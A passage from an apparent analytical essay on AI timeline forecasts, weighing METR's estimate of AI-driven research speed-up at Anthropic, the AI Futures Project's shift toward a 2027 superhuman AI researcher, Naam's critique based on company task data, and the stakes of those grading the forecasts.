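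Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

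OpenAI published richer data the same month and reached a more modest conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Perhaps AI speeds up research more at Anthropic, or perhaps the two companies' measures differ too much to compare. Readers can't tell which because the Anthropic evidence has been removed.

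### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7-fold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts that five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the same team had found reality well behind the scenario. The results differ because the August grade averaged several quantities, while the November comparison used only the speed-up from AI.

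Under the team's own model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. The team then forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. It would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

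The table gives the date for a superhuman AI researcher under each of the team's methods. Research taste means skill at choosing which ideas to test.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
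| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that AI research feeds on itself | during 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these are trend extrapolations. The last one is an internal adjustment, because it keeps the model's equations and discards the runs that disagree with the new evidence. That works well if the equations are right. But an outcome the model considered very unlikely is also evidence that the equations are wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given the model a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, and a 30% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up in that case. After observing the speed-up, the chance that the model is wrong is at least

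(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 45%.

Lifland and colleagues did look for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusions before publishing.

METR's figure could also be too high. If the total acceleration was only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.24-fold. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would not be very surprising. The dates in the table aren't independent, since most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic.

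In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without extra compute. This evidence doesn't test his more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up only once progress is several times faster than today.

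### Lifland's 2025 adjustment

In April 2025, Lifland adjusted his model's median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August 2026, he wrote that the adjusted date now looked more accurate than the model's original one.

Corrections to that model, and the AI Futures Model that replaced it, had moved the dates later, but in 2026 the forecasts moved earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median |
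|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | mid-2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Just before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An AI that can replace human researchers must also be able to code, so the last forecast implies a superhuman coder by about 2027, earlier than even the unadjusted model predicted. By Lifland's own judgment, his adjustment looked right in August but wrong in November. Both judgments compare one forecast with another, so neither tests the adjustment's accuracy. The adjustment was a sensible response to an untested model, but whether it improved the forecast depends on when the milestone arrives.

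### Company data on real work

Naam argues that forecasters who extend benchmark trends are measuring the wrong thing. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks, and calculates that the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

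His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own, because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used.

Forecasters had expected some gap between AI's time horizon on the benchmark and on real work. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. Lifland allowed for this by requiring a very long benchmark horizon, so a large gap doesn't by itself refute his forecast. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would equal only about five doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about 20 months but grow just as fast.

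Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. If that continued, a forecaster who extended the benchmark trend would be wrong about the growth rate as well as the starting point, and the error would increase every year. But four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder or vaguer work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

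METR's finding and Naam's could both be true, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and the companies' data include messy ones. METR and Naam disagree more about what caused recent progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. METR's guess of 80% implies a smaller role for such causes, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence for that guess.

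### Forecasting panels and the people who grade

Forecasting panels don't settle the matter either. The November 2026 revisions favour Lifland's and Jurkovic's April 2025 dates for a superhuman coder over the later date from FutureSearch's professional forecasters, but no superhuman coder exists yet. The panels in Epoch AI's 2023 review, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, forecast milestones that also haven't been reached.

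Very few independent outcomes are available to test the forecasts. Effective compute grew faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, time horizons grew faster than METR's first trend line, and research at Anthropic seems to have sped up more than the AI Futures Model allowed. But these are closer to one test than three, because faster algorithms contribute to all of them, and a forecaster who underestimated algorithmic progress would probably have been too slow on each.

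Most of the grading also comes from people with a stake in the answer. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, and the writer of the retrospective on biological anchors helped write AI 2027. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on their cooperation for access. Mother Jones reports that one person who co-wrote the Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. Crox and Naam graded other people's forecasts, though Naam was also arguing a case.

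Some of the dates are now close. AI 2027 forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the filtered AI Futures Model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When those dates arrive, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a forecast has come true, because the definition depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers or its AI. Most of the evidence for that would be inside the company.
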